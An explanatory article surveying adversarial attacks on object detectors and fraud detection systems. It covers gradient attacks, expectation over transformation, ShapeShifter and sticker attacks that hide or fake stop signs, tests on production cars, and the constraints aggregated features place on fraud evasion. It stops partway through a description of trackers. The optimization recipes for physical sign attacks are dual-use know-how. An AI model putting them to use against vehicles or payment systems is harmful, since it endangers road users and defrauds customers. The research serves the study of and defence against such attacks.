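# Adversarial attacks on object detection and fraud detection systems

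## How image classifiers, object detectors and fraud systems reach a decision

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately manipulates the data that a machine-learning system processes in order to get the answer they want. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. The idea is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates early demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. It also notes that two research groups independently found an effective general method in 2013, which uses the model's own mathematics to work out which changes to the input do the most damage.

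Much of the best-known work since then has dealt with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Object detectors and fraud detection systems are more complicated targets. A detector locates and names the things in a camera image, for instance for a driver-assistance system or a surveillance network. A fraud system judges payments, transfers or accounts, partly by what happened earlier. An attacker can mislead the trained model in either system in roughly the same way as an image classifier, but the model is only one step in a longer process, and the other steps change what the attacker has to do.

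### The image classifier and the standard attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network turns the list into scores, one for each class in its training data, usually scaled so that they add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A photograph might score 0.80 for "stop sign" and 0.15 for "speed limit", with the remaining 0.05 spread over the other classes.

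During training, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores for image x fit the correct label y. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, and training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts x to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as an optimization problem, which for the commonest kind of limit reads:

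maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, and ε is the budget, the most that any single value may change. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version and adds the condition that the altered pixels stay within the valid range of an image.

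The best-known shortcut to a solution comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists for every pixel how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method throws away the sizes in that list and keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value changes by ε at the same time, increasing where brightening raises the loss and decreasing where darkening does. Calculating these changes takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients in training.

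Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude m, changes of size ε that all push the total in the same direction shift it by ε × m × n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. The damage therefore comes from coordinating many tiny changes, and it grows with the number of inputs. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply. NIST mentions another explanation, which is that models rely on image features that predict the label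 well but do not align with human perception.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a picture of a panda, using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They also tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. These error rates depend on the size of ε, which for MNIST was a quarter of the full range from black to white. Changes that large are visible, although people can still read the digits.

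Attacks work better with many small steps than with one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size and resets any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became a common benchmark for that reason.

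The same two papers developed the main defence, adversarial training, which trains the model on attack examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut that stronger kind of network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, and under their strongest attacks their models were more than 89% accurate on MNIST but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but says it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

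### The object detector

A classifier returns one list of K scores, while a detector returns N boxes, each with its own K scores and four coordinates for its position (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018, *ShapeShifter*). How the detector produces those boxes matters a good deal to an attacker.

YOLO, an object detector introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), finds every object in an image in a single pass. It divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, so it outputs 98 candidate boxes whatever the image shows. Most of them should have scores near zero.

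Each box carries a confidence, which is the product of two things: the probability that the box contains any object at all, and an estimate of how well the box fits that object. The probability is the objectness. Each cell also predicts, for every class, the probability that an object there belongs to the class, supposing there is an object. YOLO multiplies everything together:

class score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

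If a detector gives a box a confidence of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "stop sign", the box's class score is their product, 0.72. An attack that lowers the confidence to 0.5 reduces the class score to 0.40, even though the probability for "stop sign" is still 0.8. An ordinary image classifier has no such separate confidence term and must choose a label for every image, whereas a detector can report that no object is present. Not all detectors compute this confidence, or objectness, score separately, but all of them have some way to report that nothing is there.

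The last term in the product, intersection over union (IoU), measures how far two boxes A and B coincide:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. In training, the calculation compares a predicted box with the correct one from the labelled data. When the detector is in use, there is no correct box, so it uses the network's estimate of the IoU instead.

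Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. First, the detector discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates, since a large object often produces several good boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all others whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the best remaining box until it has kept or deleted every box. NMS takes longer when more boxes survive the threshold, and some attacks exploit this.

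Suppose three strongly overlapping boxes cover the same stop sign, with scores of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. Without an attack, all three pass the threshold, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first and deletes the other two, and the detector reports one stop sign at 0.90. If an attacker lowers only the first score, to 0.30, that box falls below the threshold and can no longer suppress the others, so the detector still reports the stop sign, but at 0.75. To hide the sign, the attacker has to bring all three scores below 0.50. Against a classifier, the attacker would have only one output to change and would succeed as soon as another class scored highest.

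The detector is probably easier to fool than the arithmetic implies, because overlapping boxes share many pixels and a pattern that lowers one box's score will often lower the others. The attacker still has to target all of them. Chen and colleagues did this by averaging the loss over every candidate region, whereas an attack on a classifier has only one loss.

An attacker also has more possible goals against a detector than against a classifier. To hide an object, the attacker must get the score of every box on it below the threshold. To relabel it, the attacker must keep the boxes but change their class scores, and a single box that keeps the right class may be enough to spoil the attack. To create an object where there is none, the attacker needs only one box with a high score.

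The number of candidates depends on the detector's design. YOLO works in one stage, while Faster R-CNN, which Chen and colleagues attacked, works in two. A first network proposes regions that may contain an object of any kind, and a second part classifies each region and adjusts its borders. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of detector much harder to attack than a classifier because one object can lie inside many proposals of different sizes and shapes.

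Some newer detectors do not need NMS. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented one, called DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It is built on the transformer, a network design that relates every part of its input to every other part. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each slot yields either one object with its box or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object in an image with its own slot, choosing the pairing that fits best overall. The correct answer for all the remaining slots is "no object". A second box on the same object therefore counts as a mistake, so the network learns not to produce duplicates.

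The idea has since spread to the YOLO family. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a version that by default outputs one box per object, without NMS. They work for the company that develops it, and they report that YOLO models remain the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. They also report that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older and still common design for vision, continue to use NMS. Attacks that work through NMS therefore still have many targets, but fewer over time. Even without NMS, a detector does not depend on a single score as a classifier does. DETR has more slots than an image normally has objects, and nothing in its design guarantees that a second slot won't detect the object once an attack has suppressed the first.

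### The fraud detection system

A fraud system receives each payment as a short record with an amount, a time, a recipient and perhaps a device or a shop terminal. These facts about a single transaction are its raw features. They are weak evidence of fraud on their own, since a transfer of 2,500 euros is routine for one customer and alarming for another. Fraud systems therefore also compute aggregated features, such as the sum spent in the last 30 days, which combine the transaction with earlier ones. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), a survey with one author from the payments company Worldline, treats this dependence on past transactions as one of the main differences between attacking a fraud system and attacking an image classifier.

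A typical fraud detection system first applies fixed rules, such as a limit on how many payments a card may make within an hour, and a breach can block the card automatically. The system then computes the aggregated features and passes them, along with the raw ones, to a trained model, which returns a risk score. If the score exceeds the decision threshold, the system flags the transaction. Depending on the institution, it may then refuse the payment, ask the customer for further proof of identity or send the case to a human investigator. The investigators' findings become labelled data for the next round of training.

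The threshold is hard to set because fraud is rare and people can review only a small share of transactions. Suppose 1,000 of a million transactions are fraudulent. A model that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no fraud. A model that catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments produces 10,790 alerts, of which about 7% are real. Raising the threshold flags fewer honest payments and gives investigators less work, but it also lets more fraud through. An attacker's payment can look somewhat suspicious and still be accepted if it scores below the threshold, which the bank sets with its own costs in mind. Researchers measure an attack's success by the evasion rate, the share of submitted frauds that the system accepts as legitimate.

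Aggregated features restrict the attacker in a way that pixels do not. For example, suppose an account has made three transfers in the past 30 days, totalling 300 euros, and a fraudster who has taken it over now sends 2,500 euros.

| Feature over 30 days | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transfers | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 300 euros | 2,800 euros |
| Mean | 100 euros | 700 euros |

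The fraudster chose only the amount of the transfer, which determined the new sum and mean. Making the transfer also raised the count. A gradient-sign attack on the model's inputs would treat these three features as independent and might produce a count of 3.7 transfers with a sum of 2,100 and a mean of 400, which no transaction can produce. Even when the count is a whole number, the other values are constrained. With a count of 4, the mean can be 150 only if the new transfer is exactly 300 euros.

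Researchers describe this as the gap between feature space, the numbers that the model receives, and problem space, the actions that someone can carry out. NIST reports the same difficulty in computer security, where methods designed for images produced network traffic that could not exist. Lunghi and colleagues think it is generally extremely hard, and sometimes impossible, to find transactions that produce the exact feature values an attacker wants. Attackers also cannot see some features. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of frauds at a shop terminal over recent days, which neither customers nor fraudsters normally know.

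Fraudsters also get slower and less reliable feedback than someone probing an image classifier, who sees the result at once and can try again. A payment that goes through shows only that the system did not stop it immediately, because an investigator may review it later and block the card. Each attempt uses up some of the fraudster's stolen cards or accounts, which cost money. The bank also keeps adapting the model as customers' habits change, so what the fraudster learned last month may no longer hold. These obstacles do not make fraud systems safe. Lunghi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that worldwide losses from payment fraud rose from 9.84 billion dollars in 2011 to 32.39 billion in 2020. Most of that is presumably ordinary fraud, though, and as of 2023 they found only a few studies of adversarial attacks on fraud detection. They considered it an open question how many cards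 an attacker would need before such an attack became a realistic threat.

### What attackers want, what they can change and what they know

NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The most basic division is by stage. An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model, as every attack described so far does, while a poisoning attack places misleading examples in the training data. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the greater danger in fraud detection, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data and a few planted transactions make little difference among the enormous number that a payment processor handles. They also note that this argument is weaker for a system that retrains often, since it may give a lot of weight to its most recent data, and fraudsters add to that data with every payment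 they make.

Most of the attacks relevant here are what NIST calls integrity violations, in which the system keeps running but gives the wrong answer. Availability attacks try to make the system useless or slow. For example, a flood of false alarms would overwhelm a fraud department, and an image that keeps a detector's filter busy for too long would slow the detector down. NIST's remaining category is privacy attacks, which try to extract information about the model or its training data.

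An attacker's capabilities are the changes they can make to the input. The standard attack on a classifier assumes the attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has that access to a car's camera feed, but an attacker can put up a sign or wear a printed shirt. This changes only a few pixels, but it can change them by any amount. Researchers call this kind of confined, visible pattern an adversarial patch. The patch also has to work after printing, at different distances and in changing light, so attackers usually design it with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the pattern over many simulated viewing conditions. Attacks on fraud systems resemble patches more than invisible perturbations, because the attacker can freely change a few entries in the record but not the others.

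Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system completely, including the weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the system's outputs, and it matters whether these include scores or just the final decision. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when an attacker knows which features a bank computes but has never seen its model. White-box results are useful as a worst case, but they don't predict what real attackers will do, because real attackers often succeed with much less knowledge. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images,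 without using any optimization.

An attacker with black-box access can estimate gradients by trial and error, and NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a modest number for an online image service, but against a bank it could mean making up to 1,000 payments, and the attacker could lose the card on any of them.

The attacker can instead train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target (some fraud papers call it an oracle), make white-box attacks against it and then try them on the real system. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an attack made against one model to work against another. Some attacks transfer, but not all. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool their adversarially trained network and then showed them to the original network, it got 40.9% wrong, compared with 89.4% when the attack used the gradients of that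 original kind of network. According to research cited by NIST, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity both influence how well an attack transfers.

An attacker can easily get a surrogate for an object detector because trained models are free to download. Fraudsters can't download a bank's model or its customers' records, so to build a surrogate they need similar transaction data and a good guess at the features the bank computes. Even with a faithful copy of the model, they would need each stolen account's history to predict a payment's score, because the same payment can score differently on different accounts.

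## Stop signs altered to fool laboratory detectors

In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could alter a real stop sign so that an object detector would miss it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues took the sceptical view in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* in July 2017. They accepted that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier in a close-up photograph, but doubted that this mattered for cars, because a car's camera sees a sign from a constantly changing distance and angle.

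Researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found signs altered with a repeated gradient-sign attack 45% as often as it found unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres the figure was 96%, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers then stuck larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise did about as well on the altered prints as on the unaltered ones. They concluded that a car could still find the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

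These patterns were a weak test, though, because Lu and colleagues had computed each one from a single photograph without designing it to work at other distances. OpenAI replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), agreeing that standard adversarial images fail when the view changes. In one example, enlarging a picture by 0.2% disturbed the attack. But OpenAI's researchers had also made images that reliably fooled a classifier at many scales and viewpoints.

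The general method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write as:

maximize E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε, with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants. T is a set of transformations, such as rotations and changes in size or lighting, and t is one of them. E is the average over random draws, and d measures how different the two images look after the transformation. The attacker can't calculate that average exactly, so at each step they draw a few new transformations at random, apply them to the image and follow the average gradient. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint scores badly, so the optimization moves away from it.

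Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier labelled it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in 2. They also found that the attack became more conspicuous as it became more robust, because a pattern generally needs a larger change to survive a wider range of views.

### Cropped signs and whole scenes

The best-known altered stop signs fooled classifiers, as the turtle and OpenAI's images did. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that could pass for graffiti. Their classifier mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph, across 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand,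 so the classifier never had to find it.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran ordinary versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos, which the sticker researchers supplied at full resolution. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as they found real ones. They thought the result was too obvious to need a statistical test.

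They first point out that cropping a sign neatly along its edges and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of a slanted view. A detector has to find its own box around the sign, and it rarely gets the box exactly right. The usual scoring rule for detectors accepts any box with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, so a box shifted sideways by a fifth of the sign's width, which has an IoU of 0.67, passes. The pattern's position and scale are therefore unpredictable when it reaches the part of the detector that assigns labels, and it has to work across the whole range.

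The crops were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker had few pixels to overcome. According to Lu and colleagues, YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels. It also uses pixels outside the bounding box, which cropping had removed.

They also doubted, on more theoretical grounds, that one pattern could stay misleading over a whole range of distances and angles. A network that does well on ordinary test images makes few mistakes, and they saw no reason why those few should line up so neatly. They thought it simpler to suppose that the crop had removed most of the range. The turtle is evidence against this doubt, at least for classifiers, since a single printed pattern fooled the classifier in 98 of 100 varied photographs. An imprecise box does weaken the attack, but it doesn't stop it. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the sticker test with randomly placed crops that contained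 most of the sign, one of their classifiers still gave a wrong label 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time.

Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet made a physical object that fooled a detector, and that fooling a classifier was poor evidence that anyone could. They did not say that detectors were immune to such attacks.

By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made altered stop signs to fool the Faster R-CNN detector, which they described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered the detector's stop-sign score in all of them. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector on one image, but a pattern that worked across many frames had to change the sign's appearance drastically. They printed three versions and drove past them. Faster R-CNN found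 the most extreme one in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary, smaller sign nearby. It found one of the milder versions in 121 of 185 frames, a slightly higher rate than for the ordinary sign beside it.

When the researchers confined the pattern to a small region, like a sticker, the attack worked only occasionally. They suggested that predicting a bounding box acts as a natural defence. Halving the image's resolution and then restoring it undid all ten of the single-image attacks but hardly affected the large patterns. The researchers suspected that the single-image attacks rely on tiny changes that add up numerically across many pixels and are easy to disrupt, while a large pattern gives the network something to recognize.

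### ShapeShifter

In the spring of 2018, Chen and colleagues published ShapeShifter, an attack on Faster R-CNN that uses EOT. They were not convinced by the earlier sign, which the Illinois group had tested against a background of trees with so little contrast that even people found the sign hard to see. ShapeShifter also had the more ambitious goal of making the detector report a particular wrong object.

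The attack has to mislead Faster R-CNN's classification in every proposed region. Leaving out a change of variables that keeps the pixel values valid, the objective is:

minimize E[(1/m) Σᵢ L(F(rᵢ), y′)] + c · ‖x′ − x₀‖² over x′

E is the average over random background scenes and random transformations of the sign. In each scene, the detector proposes m regions r₁ to rₘ, and L(F(rᵢ), y′) measures how far its prediction for region i is from the attacker's chosen class y′. The last term penalizes the difference between the altered sign x′ and the original x₀. A small c allows a more conspicuous and more robust pattern.

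Gradients cannot pass through non-maximum suppression, so Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed and calculated gradients only for their classification. They then changed the sign slightly and repeated the process with new proposals. This approximation worked well enough.

The distance penalty alone produced signs that people had trouble reading. Chen and colleagues therefore changed only the red area and left the white lettering intact, so that a person would still recognize a stop sign. They did not try to make the changes invisible, and one of the signs looks as if someone had painted a ball in its upper right corner.

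The researchers made signs meant to be detected as a person or a sports ball, and an untargeted sign meant to cause any mistake. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%, rather than the software's default of 50%, which made the test harder for the attack. With the stronger patterns, the detector reported a person from 87% of the positions and a sports ball from 40%. For each of these two signs, the detector's top result was something other than "stop sign", or it detected nothing, from 93% of the positions. For the untargeted sign, the figure was 73%. The less conspicuous versions did much worse, and the "person" version succeeded from only 13% of the positions. Most of the attacks failed at 60 degrees because the optimization had not simulated such slanted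 views.

For the outdoor test, Chen and colleagues put each of the stronger signs next to a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour. They ran the detector on every frame.

| Altered sign | Frames | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as something else | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
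| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball) | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame, so distance and lighting can't explain the misses. It usually reported nothing for the altered signs, even the two optimized to look like something else. Getting a sign mislabelled is harder than hiding it, because a box must still score above the detection threshold.

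The indoor and outdoor results don't match well. Indoors, from 25 feet straight ahead, the detector recognized the untargeted sign as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.91. It never recognized it as a stop sign in the parking lot, although the car presumably passed through that distance. Chen and colleagues used different cameras for the two tests, and the light also differed, so a rate from one setting is at best a rough guide to another.

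The signs also worked poorly on other detectors, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses would need luck to fool it. Chen and colleagues ran seven other models on the indoor photographs, and most still detected a stop sign in most of the pictures. Six of the seven detected one in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign. But a closely related version of Faster R-CNN detected no stop sign in any of the 15 photographs of the "sports ball" sign.

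### Making a sign disappear, and making one appear

The sticker researchers had meanwhile adapted their own method to object detectors. In December 2017, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed a stickered sign that YOLO detected only once the camera was close, but they left out the algorithm. They published it in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, where they attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total.

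Their disappearance attack uses the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes as its loss:

J(x) = max P(s, b, "stop sign") over all cells s and boxes b

The optimization lowers whichever box currently has the highest value. If three boxes on the sign have values of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, it lowers the first until it falls below 0.75 and the second becomes the maximum. Once the maximum is below the detector's threshold, every other box is too. ShapeShifter instead averages over regions, so the average can be low even if the attack still fails on one region.

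The full objective also averages this loss over many scenes, as in EOT. In early trials, the patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the optimization. They added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and another for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, since fine-grained patterns blur at a distance. They tested the pattern as a poster over the whole sign and as two rectangular stickers, filming the sign while walking or moving the camera toward it from 30 feet away.

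The table gives the share of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, laboratory | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN rows show how well the patterns transferred, since Eykholt and colleagues designed them using only YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The poster transferred almost perfectly in the laboratory but much less well outdoors. The stickers lost more of their effect than the poster did, and they worked especially badly against YOLO v2 when part of the sign was out of the frame.

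These transfer rates probably overstate the attack's success. The Faster R-CNN software discarded any detection with a confidence below 80%, so a stop sign reported at 70% counted as a miss, though it would have counted as a detection under ShapeShifter's 30% rule. The YOLO v2 threshold was only 10%, which makes the misses in the upper half of the table more convincing.

Eykholt and colleagues also introduced a creation attack, in which stickers make the detector report a stop sign where there is none. The optimization first raises the objectness of a box until it passes 0.2, then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. YOLO v2 kept a box if the product of the two numbers reached 0.1, so an objectness of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 were enough.

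Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary and said the attack was sensitive to the size of the stickers, their surroundings and camera movement. The experiment was an early physical demonstration that an attacker can make a detector report objects that aren't there, as well as miss ones that are. Later attacks produce many false boxes.

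### What a frame count measures

The 72.5% miss rate comes from 215 frames in several seconds of video of one printed poster. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so they are closer to a few independent tests than to 215. The miss rate also isn't the probability that a car would run the stop sign.

The effect on a car also depends on how it combines detections across frames, so the same miss rate can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 27.5% of frames and each frame is an independent trial. Over ten frames, a system that requires at least six detections would recognize the sign about 3% of the time, while a system that requires only one would recognize it about 96% of the time. These figures don't describe a real car, because misses tend to come in runs.

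The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed as a safeguard protects the car only if the attack works in a minority of frames. Once the attack works in most frames, voting discards the remaining correct detections. Eykholt and colleagues made this point in defence of their results, but said they had tested only the detector, not a car's full control system. Cars on sale may track signs from frame to frame, which later researchers had to take into account.

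It also matters where in the approach the misses happen. Eykholt and colleagues began recording at 30 feet, which a car covers in about a second at 20 miles per hour. Their counts therefore cover the end of an approach, when a car should already be braking. Chen and colleagues started at 200 feet, which is more useful, although they drove slowly on an empty stretch.

Finally, a miss rate for altered signs is hard to interpret without one for unaltered signs filmed in the same way. Eykholt and colleagues' results include no such count, so some of their misses may be ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues did film a purchased real sign, but their altered signs were prints. In their July 2017 drive, Lu and colleagues had noticed that YOLO detected even unaltered printed signs later than a real one, because the prints were smaller and blurrier. Filming an unaltered print would have shown Chen and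 colleagues how much of the effect came from the pattern.

### Which of the objections survived

The claim that nobody had fooled a detector with a physical object was out of date within two months, partly because of work by the same people who had made it. The reasoning behind the claim held up better, since both successful attacks needed a new loss that covered many boxes or regions, and both had to simulate changes in the sign's position and size. The original stickers were designed for neatly cropped images and didn't work well enough across many boxes or when the sign's position and size changed.

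These attacks also still required large changes to the sign, with no real equivalent of the invisible perturbation used in the standard classifier attack. ShapeShifter's milder signs mostly failed, and its stronger ones were obvious to anyone who looked. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey, explains that a change must be large for a camera to capture it, and that it stands out on a traffic sign because signs have plain, uniform designs.

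Stickers may be much weaker against some detectors than others. Eykholt and colleagues fooled YOLO v2 with two rectangular stickers, but the same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames. This may explain why Lu and colleagues, who attacked Faster R-CNN, found that small patterns mostly failed.

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away in a vehicle with a front camera. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the same vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at those distances because the pattern had been optimized only against the detector. The researchers used the disagreement between the two models to recognize the attack.

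Another objection is that, even if the attacks work, an attacker has little reason to use them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, with far less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in storms, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks it. This is a good argument against treating the disappearance attack as a special danger to cars. It is less convincing where the attacker wants to go unnoticed, since someone is likely to take a bag off a sign, while a sign that seems to have graffiti on it could stay up for months.

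## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

Later researchers tested altered stop signs on production cars and in simulations of a whole driving system, because frame counts alone can't show whether the signs would make a car drive wrongly.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition built into four production cars (C1 to C4). They altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs using three attacks: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB and FTE. Researchers had designed all three against detectors anyone can download, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, so the attacks would work on a production car only if they transferred to a system they weren't designed for.

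The team tested 30 combinations of car and altered sign, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop and repeating each test three times. Only two combinations worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both were against stop-sign recognition in C2 and worked in every run, while no attack worked on the other three cars.

Three runs are enough to identify an attack that works reliably, but not to rule out one that works occasionally. An attack with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The low speed probably also made signs harder to hide. A car takes about nine seconds to cover 20 metres at 5 mph and less than two seconds at 25 mph, so the camera has many more chances to detect the sign at the lower speed.

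*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already described altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one car's commercial recognition system in real driving, and it claims to be the first such success. The newer test adds an estimate of how rarely a published attack works on a car that the attack's designers never studied.

### Cars that remember signs

Poor transfer is one explanation for the low success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that another major explanation may be memory, since three of the four cars they tested stored a sign for up to 60 seconds after recognizing it.

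Because the car keeps a sign in memory once it recognizes it, hiding a real sign becomes harder and creating a false one becomes easier. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, while one who wants to create a false sign needs only a single recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore proposed separate measures of success for the two goals.

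Some simplified arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a car has n independent chances to recognize a sign, and succeeds with probability qᵢ on chance i. Then:

P(never recognized) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time on each chance will hide it on all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the car register a false sign 10% of the time on each chance will succeed at least once 65% of the time, so it is more likely to work overall even though it would score lower frame by frame.

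*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attempt to make two production cars recognize signs that weren't there. The researchers drove past each altered image ten times while someone in the back seat watched the displays for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign left over from one run wouldn't count as a success in the next.

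The test measured what appeared on the display, not whether the car slowed down. An attacker could presumably also make the display show a 5 km/h limit by putting up an ordinary forged sign, so the attack has an advantage over a forged sign only if people don't recognize the image as a sign.

### How a tracker filters out errors

Many driving systems also have a tracker, which works over shorter periods than sign memory. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design, which repeats these steps for every frame:

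1. The tracker predicts where each known object will be, based on its last position and velocity. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines its own prediction with each new measurement.
2. The detector returns its boxes for the new frame.
3. The tracker pairs the boxes with the known objects, usually by how much they overlap.
4. It corrects the position and velocity of every object that has a matching box.
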